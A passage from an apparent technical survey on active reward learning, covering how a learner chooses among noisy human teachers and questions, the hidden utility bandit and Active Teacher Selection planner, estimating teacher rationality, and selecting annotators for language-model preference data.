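Barnett and colleagues found the best $\beta$ for a range of bell-shaped beliefs about a single weight. A higher $\beta$ was better when the belief was wide or centred on zero. When the belief was narrow and lay mostly on one side of zero, the sign was already clear and a lower $\beta$ was better, about 1 for some beliefs.

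### The restaurant experiment

They then tested the rule in simulation with 21 teachers, whose $\beta$ values were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. They drew the three true weights at random between −10 and 10, and the learner began with a uniform belief over that range. It asked 100 questions, and they repeated the experiment 100 times with new weights. They compared both versions of the rule with three simpler policies: always asking the teacher with the highest $\beta$, asking a random teacher, and always asking the teacher with $\beta = 1$, a value researchers often assume by default. All the policies faced the same pairs of restaurants.

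Both versions of the rule beat all three simpler policies on mean squared error and log loss, and each version did best on the measure whose expected value it minimised. As expected, the rule chose teachers with a high $\beta$ at first and teachers with a lower $\beta$ as the belief narrowed.

The scale of the weights makes the finding less striking. Under the learner's initial belief, the gap between two random restaurants has a standard deviation of about 30. At a gap of 30, a teacher with $\beta = 1$ would make a mistake about once in ten trillion answers. Even the teacher with $\beta = 0.2$, the least reliable apart from the pure guesser, would make one only once in 400. The most informative $\beta$ would be 0.08, which none of the 21 teachers had. On typical pairs, the experiment therefore compares teachers who rarely make mistakes with teachers who almost never do, so it is much weaker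 evidence for asking people who are often wrong.

The experiment also measures error in the estimated weights, not the quality of the recommendations, and a larger error doesn't always mean worse recommendations. If the true weights are (5, 0, −5) and the learner estimates (10, 0, −10), the squared error is 50, but the estimate still ranks every restaurant correctly. An estimate of (5, 3, −5) has a squared error of only 9 but can put two restaurants in the wrong order.

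### What the finding depends on

If a learner only has to decide which of two items is better, a less noisy teacher, meaning one with a higher $\beta$, is never worse. The size of the gap in value matters when the learner has to make trade-offs. Suppose a teacher with $\beta = 1$ prefers A to B 95 percent of the time and B to C 70 percent of the time. The gaps are 2.94 and 0.85, so an even chance of A or C is worth more than B for certain. A perfect teacher who compared the same items would reveal only that A is better than B and B is better than C, which doesn't settle that choice. Size also matters if the learner has to weigh an improvement against a drawback in the same units, such as the burden of another question.

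The calculation also requires knowing $\beta$, because a comparison cannot separate $\beta$ from the gap, as *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) also shows. A learner that takes a teacher's $\beta$ to be 2 when it is 1 will estimate every gap at half its true size. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may not have these values, and the next section covers ways to estimate them. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports, from simulations and a study with real people, that assuming too high a rationality parameter can badly damage what the robot learns. Chan and colleagues found that treating a person with a systematic bias as merely noisy could be worse for the robot than ignoring the person's behaviour altogether. A model with the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often good enough.

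Even a known error rate helps only if mistakes become more common as the gap shrinks. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a study of robots that learn from comparisons, contrasts the Boltzmann-rational teacher with a "mistaken" one, which answers correctly except that a fixed 10 or 15 percent of its answers are reversed. This second teacher errs as often on easy pairs as on hard ones, so the learner can't infer the gap from how often it errs. If careless annotators are more like this, as in the expert-or-guesser model, the learner has no reason to prefer them.

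Finally, the learner needs independent answers. People tend to repeat themselves, so the learner cannot find out how often a person errs on a pair by asking about it again. The restaurant model partly avoids this problem because every pair tests the same three weights, which lets the learner pool mistakes across different pairs. Pooling still fails if one person's mistakes have a common cause. For example, someone who always overrates cleanliness will look like an accurate judge with different weights.

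### Choosing the question instead of the teacher

Most research on active reward learning deals with a single teacher and lets the learner choose the question. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose questions by *volume removal*. Each answer makes some weights less plausible, and the rule picks the question expected to remove the most probability from the belief before it is rescaled. If $P(q)$ is the learner's forecast of answer $q$, the expected volume removed is

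$$1 - \sum_q P(q)^2$$

With two options, a question scores highest when the learner forecasts a 50:50 split. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that a question with two identical options therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the answer is worthless. In their example, a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, asks a person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. They conclude that the method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually got stuck on a less extreme one.

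Barnett and colleagues reject volume removal for choosing teachers, arguing that a higher $\beta$ removes more volume without necessarily making the belief more accurate. The formula points to a different reason, since a teacher who guesses also produces a 50:50 forecast on every question. A learner that maximised the expected volume removed could therefore ask only guessers.

Bıyık and colleagues choose the question with the greatest *information gain*, where $H$ is entropy:

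$$H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid w)\big]$$

The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question has an answer that the learner cannot predict but the person can give with confidence. Two identical options score 1 bit minus 1 bit, which is zero. A pair scores the full bit if the person would firmly prefer one option under half of the possible weights and the other option under the other half.

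In simulations of four tasks, the robot learned faster with information gain than with volume removal. People also found the information-gain questions easier. The researchers tested 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 on a real robot, and each person answered 15 questions chosen by each method. On the simulated tasks, participants preferred the behaviour learned through information gain. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), a longer study, also reports faster learning with information gain. Bıyık and colleagues also assign each question a penalty and prove that the robot should stop as soon as no question is expected to provide enough information to outweigh its penalty. This myopic test is enough here because the goal is information, and an answer about the same weights is never expected to provide more information later than it would now. In the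 image example, where only the final judgement mattered, the same test stopped too early.

The log-loss rule for teachers maximises this same information gain, but it varies the teacher for a fixed question rather than the reverse. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues describe the general problem as choosing the comparison and the annotator together.

A learner that can choose both the teacher and the question has much less use for noisy teachers, because it can ask a reliable teacher a harder question instead. Suppose the true weight on cleanliness is 1 and the teacher has $\beta = 10$. If two restaurants differ by one point, the teacher almost never errs, and an answer gives 0.005 units of information about the weight. If they differ by only 0.24 points, $\beta$ times the gap is 2.4 and the information rises to 0.439, the most any teacher could give on the one-point pair.

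The reliable teacher is even more useful for learning how to weigh features against each other. The learner can construct a pair whose advantages almost cancel, such as a much cleaner restaurant against a much spicier one. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* confirms that a given teacher's answer is most informative about the gap in value between two options when the teacher is about equally likely to choose either. At an even split, the information is $\beta^2/4$, which is 25 for a teacher with $\beta = 10$ and 0.25 for one with $\beta = 1$. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies the same principle to language models by looking for pairs of replies with very different features but an uncertain outcome.

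The case for noisy teachers is therefore strongest when the learner cannot tailor its questions, as in the restaurant experiment, where the pairs were random. A fixed collection of items can also lack close enough pairs. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) independently proves that the most rational teacher is not always the most informative.

### A robot that asks about what it was taught badly

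One person can also be a reliable teacher on some features and a poor one on others. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, studied people who pay attention to only some features of a task when they show a robot how to carry something, such as a mug of coffee. They represent this with a separate $\beta$ for each feature, which is zero for a feature that the person ignored.

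Their robot first sorts the features into those the demonstrations taught well, those they taught badly, and those irrelevant to the task. It keeps what it learned about the weights of the first group, discards what it learned about the second, and assumes that the weights of the third are close to zero. It then picks comparisons by information gain. Since most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the badly taught features, this automatically favors comparisons about them.

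In simulations with a robot arm, Merker and colleagues compared this with a robot that also used information gain but treated the demonstrations as reliable. They used the true reward function to score the behaviour each robot would choose. The edited belief gave results 13.0 percent better on average after five questions and 11.3 percent better after ten. The largest gain, 30.8 percent, came after four questions in the case where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a nearby person and whether a utensil was pointing at them. The method depends on the initial sorting, because a robot that wrongly classifies a feature as badly taught discards good information and needs several questions to recover it.

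The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about. In a study with 12 people, the edited belief and this explanation each improved learning significantly, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test the sorting. In the simulations, explanations helped at first but hindered learning when there was only one neglected feature. A person who attends only to the distance between the mug and the laptop gives no information about how much that distance matters compared with keeping the mug upright.

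## Planning when to ask and whom in a hidden utility bandit

Barnett and colleagues' rule selects a teacher for each question but doesn't determine whether to ask one, because their learner has nothing else to do and loses nothing by asking. A recommender can't make a recommendation in a turn it uses to consult an expert, so it also has to decide when it knows enough. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) built this decision into a model called the *hidden utility bandit* (HUB). Their planner for it is called Active Teacher Selection (ATS). In the May 2026 revision, they describe Barnett and colleagues' rule as a single-step approximation to ATS.

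### A recommender with three professors

In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several arms. Each arm gives a random reward drawn from its own fixed distribution, and the learner sees every reward. In a hidden utility bandit (HUB), the learner sees which item an arm produces but not the item's utility. The teachers know the items' utilities but reveal them only through noisy comparisons.

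The main example is a system that recommends artificial-intelligence conferences to a PhD student. Papers come in three types, and each type has a hidden relevance score. Freedman and colleagues chose the numbers arbitrarily:

| Conference | Application papers (score 8) | Benchmark papers (score 5) | Theory papers (score 1) | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
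| ICML | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Each day, the system either recommends a conference, from which the student reads one random paper, or asks one of three professors to compare two randomly chosen types of paper. The professors have rationality parameters of 0, 0.01 and 50, so Professor 1 guesses and Professor 3 almost never errs. The only drawback of asking a professor is that the student reads no paper that day.

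Formally, a HUB consists of

- a set of items and a utility function $U$ that gives each item a value,
- a set of arms, each with a distribution $D^k$ over the items,
- a rationality parameter $\beta^m$ and a cost $f^m$ for each teacher,
- a query profile $Q(i,j)$, the probability that a question compares items $i$ and $j$,
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

The learner knows all of these except $U$ and the arm distributions. The teachers share one utility function, so the model treats every disagreement between them as noise.

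Knowing the order of the three types is not enough to choose a conference. If Application papers scored 6 instead of 8, the order would stay the same, but ICML would be slightly better than ICLR (5.2 against 5.0). Freedman and colleagues point out that the noisy Professor 2 may therefore be more informative than Professor 3, because a teacher's mistakes show how large a gap is, as explained in the previous section.

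With $\beta = 0.01$, however, the effect is too weak to use. Professor 2 prefers Application to Benchmark papers with probability 0.5075 if the score is 8 and 0.5025 if it is 6. These probabilities imply that the system would need about 59,000 such comparisons before the evidence typically favoured the right score by 19 to 1, but the experimental runs last 1,000 steps. If the professor's $\beta$ were 1, about 17 comparisons would be enough.

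### The same problem as a POMDP

ATS first converts the HUB into a POMDP:

| Piece | The paper example |
|---|---|
| States | Every combination of relevance scores and conference distributions |
| Actions | Recommend one of three conferences, or ask one of three professors |
| Transition function | The state never changes |
| Observations | The type of the paper, or two types and the professor's preference between them |
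| Observation function | $D^k(i)$ for a paper of type $i$ from conference $k$; $Q(i,j)\,P(i \text{ preferred to } j)$ for a professor's reply |
| Reward function | The conference's expected relevance, $\sum_i U(i)\,D^k(i)$, or minus the professor's fee |

The learner never observes its reward, so it can't find the best conference by trial and error. It has to compute each conference's expected relevance from its belief about what the conference publishes and what those papers are worth. It learns the first from recommendations and the second from professors.

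The state does not include the teachers' competence. The learner is given the value of every $\beta$, whereas in the image example at the start it had to infer how good each teacher was.

Freedman and colleagues class the HUB as an assistance game, in which a person and an AI system work together towards the person's goals. In general assistance games, people may choose their behaviour to teach the system, which makes the problem far harder. A HUB avoids this difficulty because its teachers reply only when asked and always follow the Boltzmann formula.

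They also restrict utilities and probabilities to a grid of values, which makes the number of states finite but still large. If, for example, each of the three scores can take ten values and the probabilities are multiples of 0.2, there are 1,000 sets of scores and 21 distributions for each conference, or about 9.3 million states in all.

In a smaller example, suppose the system knows what each conference publishes and considers only two sets of scores possible, each equally likely. Application papers score 8 in the first set and 2 in the second, while Benchmark papers score 5 and Theory papers score 1 in both. ICLR is then worth 6.6 per day under the first set and 1.8 under the second, while ICML is worth 5.6 and 4.4. Without further information, ICML is the best choice, with an average of 5.0 per day.

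If the system asks Professor 3 to compare Application with Benchmark papers, it can then recommend ICLR or ICML as appropriate, for an average of 5.5 a day. Asking takes the place of one day's recommendation, worth 5.0, and adds an average of 0.5 on every later day. With a discount factor of 0.99, asking first is worth 544.5 and not asking is worth 500. But a planner that looked only a few days ahead would count the lost 5.0 and almost none of the later gains.

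### How POMCPOW searches

ATS plans with POMCPOW (partially observable Monte Carlo planning with observation widening), which Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017) introduced in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*. Before each real step, POMCPOW simulates many possible futures from the current belief and picks the action that did best on average, rather than working out in advance what to do under every possible belief.

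The simulations build a search tree that alternates between actions and observations. A path through the tree might be "ask Professor 3, hear that Application beats Benchmark, recommend ICLR, see a Theory paper". Each simulation adds to the tree as follows:

1. *Draw a particle.* A particle is one complete guess at the hidden state, here a set of scores and a distribution for each conference. The planner draws it from its current belief and treats it as the truth at the start of the simulation.
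2. *Choose an action.* At each point $h$ in the tree, the planner picks the action $a$ with the highest value of
$$\hat V(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\log N(h)}{N(h,a)}}$$
where $\hat V$ is the action's average return so far, $N(h)$ and $N(h,a)$ count visits to the point and uses of the action there, and $c$ sets the amount of exploration. The second term is large for actions that the planner has rarely tried.
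3. *Simulate an observation.* The particle determines how likely each result is. The planner may open a new branch for the result only while the number of branches is at most $kN^{\alpha}$, where $N$ is the number of times it has tried this action here and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants. Otherwise, it follows an existing branch. This limit is called *progressive widening*.
4. *Store the particle with a weight.* The planner adds the particle to the collection at the end of the branch. The weight is the probability of that branch's observation if the particle were true.
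5. *Continue or estimate.* If the branch already existed, the planner draws a particle from the collection there, in proportion to the weights, and returns to step 2. If the branch is new, it estimates the rest of the future with a *rollout*, a quick simulation that follows a simple fixed rule.
6. *Update the averages.* The planner adds up the discounted rewards along the path and uses the total to update the average return of each action it took.

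After the last simulation, the planner takes the action with the highest average return, observes a real paper or a real reply, updates its belief and starts again.

The weights in step 4 represent the belief the learner would hold after each reply. When the planner simulates a question to Professor 3 and follows the branch where Application beats Benchmark, a particle with scores of 8 and 5 gets nearly the full weight, and one with scores of 2 and 5 gets almost none. On the same branch for Professor 2, the weights are in the ratio 0.5075 to 0.4925. The simulated belief hardly changes, so the simulation gives no reason to ask Professor 2.

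Earlier planners kept unweighted particles and grouped them only if they had produced exactly the same observation. When observations are continuous, that never happens, so every branch ends up with a single particle. The planner then acts as if it will know the true state after one step and assigns no value to gathering information. Sunberg and Kochenderfer tested this on a task where an agent must stop exactly at the origin of a line but can locate itself accurately only near position 10. The reward is 100 for stopping at the origin, −100 for stopping elsewhere and −1 for each step. POMCPOW detoured toward position 10 to locate itself and scored 56 on average, while planners with single-particle beliefs scored about −7.

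The paper example does not have this difficulty because a recommendation has only three possible results and a question has only six (three pairs with two replies each). With $k = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, for instance, the limit would stop mattering after about nine visits. POMCP, an older planner without weights, scored 61 on Sunberg and Kochenderfer's task when they grouped the observations into discrete bins. ATS might therefore do as well with a simpler planner, but Freedman and colleagues do not test this.

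The rollout rule matters more. Freedman and colleagues compared three rules: take random actions, recommend random conferences, or find the conference that looks best under the current belief and recommend it every time. The last rule, which they call *best arm*, gave the highest reward. Their explanation is that it most closely matches what the learner will actually do.

In the example with two sets of scores, the average day in a best-arm rollout is worth 5.5 after Professor 3's reply and 5.0 without it. When rollouts choose conferences at random, the average day is worth 3.9 whether or not the system has asked, because the choices don't depend on the reply. With random rollouts, the question therefore looks like a wasted day unless the tree extends far enough to show the benefit.

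Freedman and colleagues write that ATS inherits from POMCPOW a guarantee that its choice converges on the best action for its current belief as the number of simulations grows. However, Sunberg and Kochenderfer left POMCPOW's theoretical properties to later work, and Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg reported in *Sparse Tree Search Optimality Guarantees in POMDPs with Continuous Observation Spaces* that it still had no such guarantee. They proved one for a simplified relative, which is too slow for anything but toy problems because it explores every branch.

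Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) showed more generally, in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, that planning with a finite set of weighted particles can come close to the optimum. They also note that POMCP's inventors claimed convergence for discrete problems. Convergence is thus plausible for the discrete HUBs in the experiments, but these works do not prove it for POMCPOW. Freedman and colleagues rely on experiments and give no bound on how close ATS comes to the optimum with a limited number of simulations.

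### The conference experiment

They tested ATS on 20 versions of the conference problem, each with its own scores and distributions, and ran each method 25 times for 1,000 steps on every version. They compared it with two kinds of baseline:

- *Naive* learners alternate at random between recommending conferences and questioning Professor 2 for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps. They then estimate all the hidden quantities and recommend the conference that looks best for the rest of the run.
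- *Random* learners choose either among all six actions or among the three conferences only.

ATS earned the highest discounted reward. The naive learners with 100 or 200 exploratory steps recommended the best conference about as often as ATS, but they earned less because they spent longer exploring. ATS asked fewer questions at the start and kept asking occasionally throughout the run. It also estimated the relevance scores more accurately than the naive learners.

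Freedman and colleagues also ran a version of ATS that decides when to ask but gets a random professor each time, which they compare to standard reinforcement learning from human feedback. This version earned less and recommended all three conferences about equally often, so it usually failed to find the best one. In another experiment, they charged ATS fees for asking the three professors, in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3. As fees rose, ATS asked fewer questions, took longer to find the best conference and earned slightly less.

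The successful methods "identify the best conference" in the sense that they recommended it on roughly half to two thirds of steps. This estimate follows from figures given by Freedman and colleagues. The methods recommended the best conference about three times as often as the learner with six random actions, which chooses it one sixth of the time, and about twice as often as the learner with three, which chooses it one third of the time.

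The naive learners were also weak baselines. The next table shows values calculated from the example task, not reported results. The calculation uses a discount factor of 0.99, the value given for the comparison of ATS with and without a choice of professor, and assumes that each naive learner finds the best conference as soon as it stops exploring.

| Method | Discounted total |
|---|---|
| Best conference from the first step | 660 |
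| Random conferences throughout | 513 |
| Naive, 50 exploratory steps | 501 |
| Naive, 100 exploratory steps | 404 |
| Naive, 200 exploratory steps | 311 |
| Random choice among all six actions | 257 |

With this discount factor, the first 100 steps carry 63 percent of the total weight, and the naive learners recommend nothing on half of their exploratory steps. On this task, even a naive learner that learned perfectly would earn less than one that recommended conferences blindly. Much of ATS's lead may come from exploring for a shorter time, and a better-tuned fixed schedule could also shorten exploration.

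The choice of Professor 2 is a more serious handicap, because a teacher with $\beta = 0.01$ is right only 50.5 percent of the time at a gap of 2. A naive learner with 200 exploratory steps asks about 100 questions, or 33 per pair of types. Its estimate of each gap would have a standard error of about 35, while the true gaps in the example are 3, 4 and 7. It should therefore choose among the conferences almost at random, but the reported results are much better than that. The published pseudocode draws a random teacher for each question, while the text describes one preselected teacher, so the runs may have differed from the description in other ways too.

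Freedman and colleagues attribute the gap between ATS and the naive learners to ATS mixing questions with recommendations instead of following a rigid schedule. But ATS could also consult Professor 3, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of choosing when to ask from the benefit of choosing whom to ask.

The version with random professors better isolates the second benefit, choosing whom to ask, although that benefit would be much smaller if the three professors had similar ability. Professor 3 settles the order of any pair with one answer, and five or six questions about random pairs are enough on average to cover all three. A random professor is right about 67 percent of the time, so a system that cannot tell which professor replied needs about 37 questions, or 12 per pair, before the evidence typically favours the right order of each pair by even 19 to 1. On the example task,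 a system that spends more than 25 days asking before it finds the best conference gains nothing over blind recommendations. For a planner that gets random professors, giving up on learning may therefore be the right choice.

ATS also receives all three values of $\beta$ before it begins, so it doesn't have to work out that Professor 3 is the good one. The experiment shows that a planner can use known differences in competence, but not that it can learn them.

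### Tests as teachers

The second experiment applies the model to a vaccine trial. The items are a patient's symptoms, the arms are two vaccines and the option of no vaccine, and the teachers are three kinds of COVID-19 test. Freedman and colleagues assign utilities of 8 to no symptoms, 3 to a cough and 0.5 to a fever.

| Arm | No symptoms | Cough | Fever | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
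| Vaccine A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Vaccine B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 5.75 |
| No vaccine | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 5.0 |

| Test | $\beta$ | Price in dollars | Cost in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom survey | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.006 |
| Antigen test | 1.32 | 42 | 0.21 |
| RT-PCR test | 2.54 | 62 | 0.31 |

The text gives 0.05 as the factor for converting dollars to model costs, but the costs in the table match a factor of 0.005. This problem has five times as many states as the conference problem because it uses a finer grid of utilities and probabilities. Freedman and colleagues again ran each method 25 times for 1,000 steps, this time on a single task.

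ATS and the learner that picks random arms both earned high rewards. The random learner, which never tests anyone, earned slightly more than ATS but did not identify the best vaccine. ATS identified it with few tests, while the naive learners used far more to do so. Freedman and colleagues therefore conclude that only ATS achieved both goals of the trial, which were to identify the best vaccine and to limit infections along the way.

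Identifying the best vaccine helps ATS only if it increases the reward that ATS maximises. By that reward alone, the learner that never tested did better. An optimal planner would do at least as well as random choice on average over the problems it considers possible, but it could do worse on a particular task.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that the random learner did well because it avoided high testing costs, but the steps lost to testing seem to matter more. An RT-PCR test costs 0.31, while the step it uses up could have gone to an arm worth at least 5.0. With a discount factor of 0.99, always giving Vaccine A is worth 750 and choosing arms at random is worth 608. ATS must therefore have lost the equivalent of about 21 full steps at the start, through testing or trying worse arms. In a real trial, doctors can test one patient and still vaccinate another, so the model overstates the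 loss from testing.

### Where the rationality parameters come from

The planner needs a value of $\beta$ for every teacher. Freedman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that these values are known, and propose estimating them from earlier comparisons before ATS starts. They note in a footnote that $\beta$ could instead be added to the hidden state, which would let the planner learn about teachers as it goes but make the problem less tractable.

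To estimate $\beta$, the learner needs a pair of items whose order it knows. If $P$ is the probability that the teacher prefers the *worse* item and $\Delta$ is the size of the gap, inverting the Boltzmann formula gives

$$\beta = \frac{1}{\Delta}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{1}{P}-1\right)$$

A teacher who prefers the worse item 20 percent of the time at a gap of 2 has $\beta = \ln(4)/2 = 0.69$. If the learner doesn't know the gap, it can find only the product $\beta\Delta = 1.39$. If a second teacher prefers the worse item of the same pair 40 percent of the time, the product for that teacher is $\ln(1.5) = 0.41$, so the first teacher's $\beta$ is 3.4 times the second's, whatever the gap is.

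However much data is collected, comparisons can reveal only the ratios between teachers' $\beta$ values and the ratios between utility gaps, not their absolute values. Multiplying every $\beta$ by a constant $c$ and dividing every utility by $c$ does not change the probability of any answer. The same is true of skill and easiness in the model by Whitehill and colleagues.

When questions are free, as in the main conference experiment, overestimating all utilities by the same factor doesn't affect the plan. Correcting the error shrinks all rewards by that factor, including the reward the system gives up by asking, so the best action stays the same. The error matters once teachers charge a fee. Suppose the system estimates that an answer would improve its recommendations by 3 units, and the fee is 2 units. It would ask, but if it has overestimated all utilities by a factor of two, the improvement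 is worth only 1.5 units and it should not.

Comparisons also don't reveal the overall level of the utilities. Relevance scores of 18, 15 and 11 would produce the same answers as 8, 5 and 1, but a day without a recommendation from ICLR would lose 16.6 points of relevance instead of 6.6. The HUB handles both problems by assuming a known range of possible utilities, so the plan depends partly on how well the designer chose that range.

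Freedman and colleagues tested the estimator on two teachers with $\beta = 0.01$ and $\beta = 1$. After 1,000 random steps, they estimated both values and rescaled them so that the larger was 1. Over 100 simulations, the mean squared error was 0.061, which they take as evidence that the procedure is accurate.

The square root of 0.061 is about 0.25, so the typical error was 25 times the weaker teacher's true value. The rescaling also removes all error from whichever estimate is larger. A method that always reported 1 for the stronger teacher and 0 for the weaker one would have a squared error of at most 0.0001. The result shows that the estimator can usually distinguish a good teacher from a very bad one, but not that it can measure the ratio between their values.

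The three professors would be even harder to measure. Professor 3 would almost never prefer the worse type of paper, so the estimate of $\beta$ would be infinite. A learner would need about 4,800 answers to tell Professor 2 from Professor 1, who guesses, even on the easiest pair, Application against Theory.

The vaccine trial shows how a mismatch between the scales of $\beta$ and the utilities can distort a teacher's accuracy. Freedman and colleagues took each test's sensitivity, the share of infected people it detects, as the probability that it "prefers" a healthy patient to an infected one. The published values of $\beta$ correspond to sensitivities of 59, 79 and 93 percent if the utility gap between healthy and infected is 1. But the gap between no symptoms and a fever in the utility table is 7.5. If the simulation used both sets of numbers as printed, the survey was right about that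 pair 94 percent of the time and the antigen test 99.995 percent of the time. Keeping the original sensitivities at that gap would have required dividing the $\beta$ values by 7.5, to give 0.05, 0.18 and 0.34. The simulated tests may therefore have been far more accurate than the real ones. Sensitivity also ignores false alarms, so a test that declared everyone infected would count as perfect.

### How many answers a pair needs

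The 2026 version adds two bounds on the number of questions. If $p$ is the accuracy of the worst teacher on the hardest pair, $r$ the number of right answers the learner needs, $N$ the number of items and $\kappa$ the desired confidence, the printed bounds are

$$t \le \frac{r(1-p)}{p\,\kappa} \qquad\text{and}\qquad t \ge \frac{\log(\kappa/p)\,N(N-1)}{2\log(1-p)}$$

The left-hand bound is meant to cap the number of questions needed to learn the utilities. The right-hand one is a minimum for getting a right answer about every pair at least once. Both should grow as the learner demands more confidence, but they shrink. The next table uses an accuracy of 0.7, ten right answers and three items:

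| Confidence | Printed upper bound | Questions needed for ten right answers | Printed lower bound | Questions needed for a right answer on each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8.6 | 14 | 0.8 | 3 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 19 | −0.8 | 9 |

In the last column, the stated confidence applies to each pair separately. At 95 percent confidence, the printed lower bound is negative, and the printed upper bound implies that the learner can collect ten right answers from fewer than five questions. In the proof of the upper bound, $t$ counts only the wrong answers, but even with that definition the learner should allow for nine wrong answers, not 4.5.

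Both proofs mistakenly use the probability that the learner waits through an exact number of wrong answers. They should use the probability that it has enough right answers after a given number of questions. For at least one right answer about a pair, that probability is $1-(1-p)^t$. Requiring it to be at least $\kappa$ gives $t \ge \log(1-\kappa)/\log(1-p)$, which does grow with confidence.

Even a corrected version would answer a question of little practical use, since the learner can't recognise a right answer when it gets one. It can take the majority of several answers. If the answers are independent and each is right with probability $p$ above one half, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the majority of $n$ answers is wrong with probability at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$. To keep this below a chosen level $\delta$, the learner needs

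$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,(p-\tfrac12)^2}$$

For an accuracy of 0.7 and 95 percent confidence, this is $2.996/0.08 = 37.4$, so 38 answers per pair are enough. For 99 percent confidence, it is 58. To be 95 percent confident about all three pairs at once, the learner can divide the 5 percent risk equally between them, which takes 52 answers per pair. Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation shows that about 15 answers are enough for 95 percent confidence for one pair.

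In this formula, accuracy matters much more than confidence. A teacher who is right 50.5 percent of the time, like Professor 2 at a gap of 2, would need to give about 60,000 answers per pair. These figures cover only the order of each pair, and they don't hold if one person keeps repeating the same mistake.

### What the model leaves out

Freedman and colleagues deliberately kept the problems small. With only a few items and a grid of possible values, the learner can compute its belief exactly, so errors in approximating a reward function don't obscure the effect of choosing teachers. They describe computing the belief as the main obstacle to using ATS on larger problems. When a neural network represents the reward function, the learner would need an approximate belief over the network's parameters, for example from an ensemble of separately trained networks, which they call a significant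 engineering challenge.

They also chose tasks where learning the utilities is harder than acting on them. Once the recommender has learned the scores and the distributions, it only has to compare three numbers. Fine-tuning a language model requires both learning utilities and a difficult optimisation over an enormous number of possible replies, and they leave that combination to future work.

The assumption that all teachers share one utility function excludes real differences in taste. Freedman and colleagues regard these differences as an open problem for social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences. They also warn that biased estimates of $\beta$ could lead the system to consult some groups of people less than others.

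## Choosing annotators for language-model preference data

Freedman and colleagues tested their planner on problems with three items. A developer training a language model collects preferences over an open-ended range of replies, often from many annotators, and has far more than three values to learn.

According to Liu and colleagues, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on replies that people have written. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's replies to the same prompt, because choosing between two replies is often easier than writing an ideal one. The developer later trains the model on a reward fitted to these comparisons, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. One of their examples comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements of replies from several models. A user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob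 Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking the latest sources. The user preferred the second reply, and the dataset stores the prompt, both replies and the choice.

A reward model is often a language model whose last layer produces a single score. In the simplest version, the network turns a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ into a list of features $\phi(x,y)$, which has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. If the weights are $\theta$ and the features of two replies differ by $z = \phi(x,y_1)-\phi(x,y_2)$, their rewards differ by $\theta\cdot z$. The developer chooses the weights that make the recorded choices most probable under the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 1$ for every annotator, so a careless annotator's choice counts as much as a careful one's. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026)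 lists a related assumption behind the standard process, that combining the answers of annotators who disagree recovers the true signal.

Annotators often disagree about which language-model response is better. Reports from 2020 to 2022 put the disagreement rate between 23 and 37 percent. If two annotators were equally accurate and made mistakes independently, these rates would correspond to accuracies of 87 and 75 percent. Some of the disagreement reflects different values rather than error, a distinction covered in the next section.

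More recent figures describe reliability instead of disagreement. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) fitted Dawid and Skene's error tables to two public datasets with three possible answers: the first reply is better, the second is better, or they tie. Each annotator's score is the average of the diagonal of their table, and someone who answers at random would score 0.33. The 227 annotators of the MultiPref dataset averaged 0.646. Most of those who scored below 0.4 had labelled very few pairs, so their scores are poor evidence of their ability. In the HelpSteer2 dataset, scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, with an average of 0.617. But HelpSteer2 doesn't record who gave each label, so these scores are for six positions in the records, each of which Huang and colleagues treated as one person.

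### Selecting the conversation and the annotator together

A developer who knows that annotators vary in reliability can take this into account before paying for labels. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes a method that chooses both the conversation (a prompt with two replies) and the annotator who labels it. Each annotator $j$ has a separate rationality parameter $\beta_j^{(k)}$ for each category $k$ of prompt, so the same person can be reliable about law and unreliable about music.

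The method keeps track of what it has learned in an *information matrix*:

$$H = \sum_s \beta_s^2\, p_s(1-p_s)\, z_s z_s^\top$$

The sum runs over the answers so far, and $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first reply. The factor $\beta_s^2 p_s(1-p_s)$ is the Fisher information described in the discussion of noisy teachers, and $z_s z_s^\top$ identifies the combination of features the answer was about.

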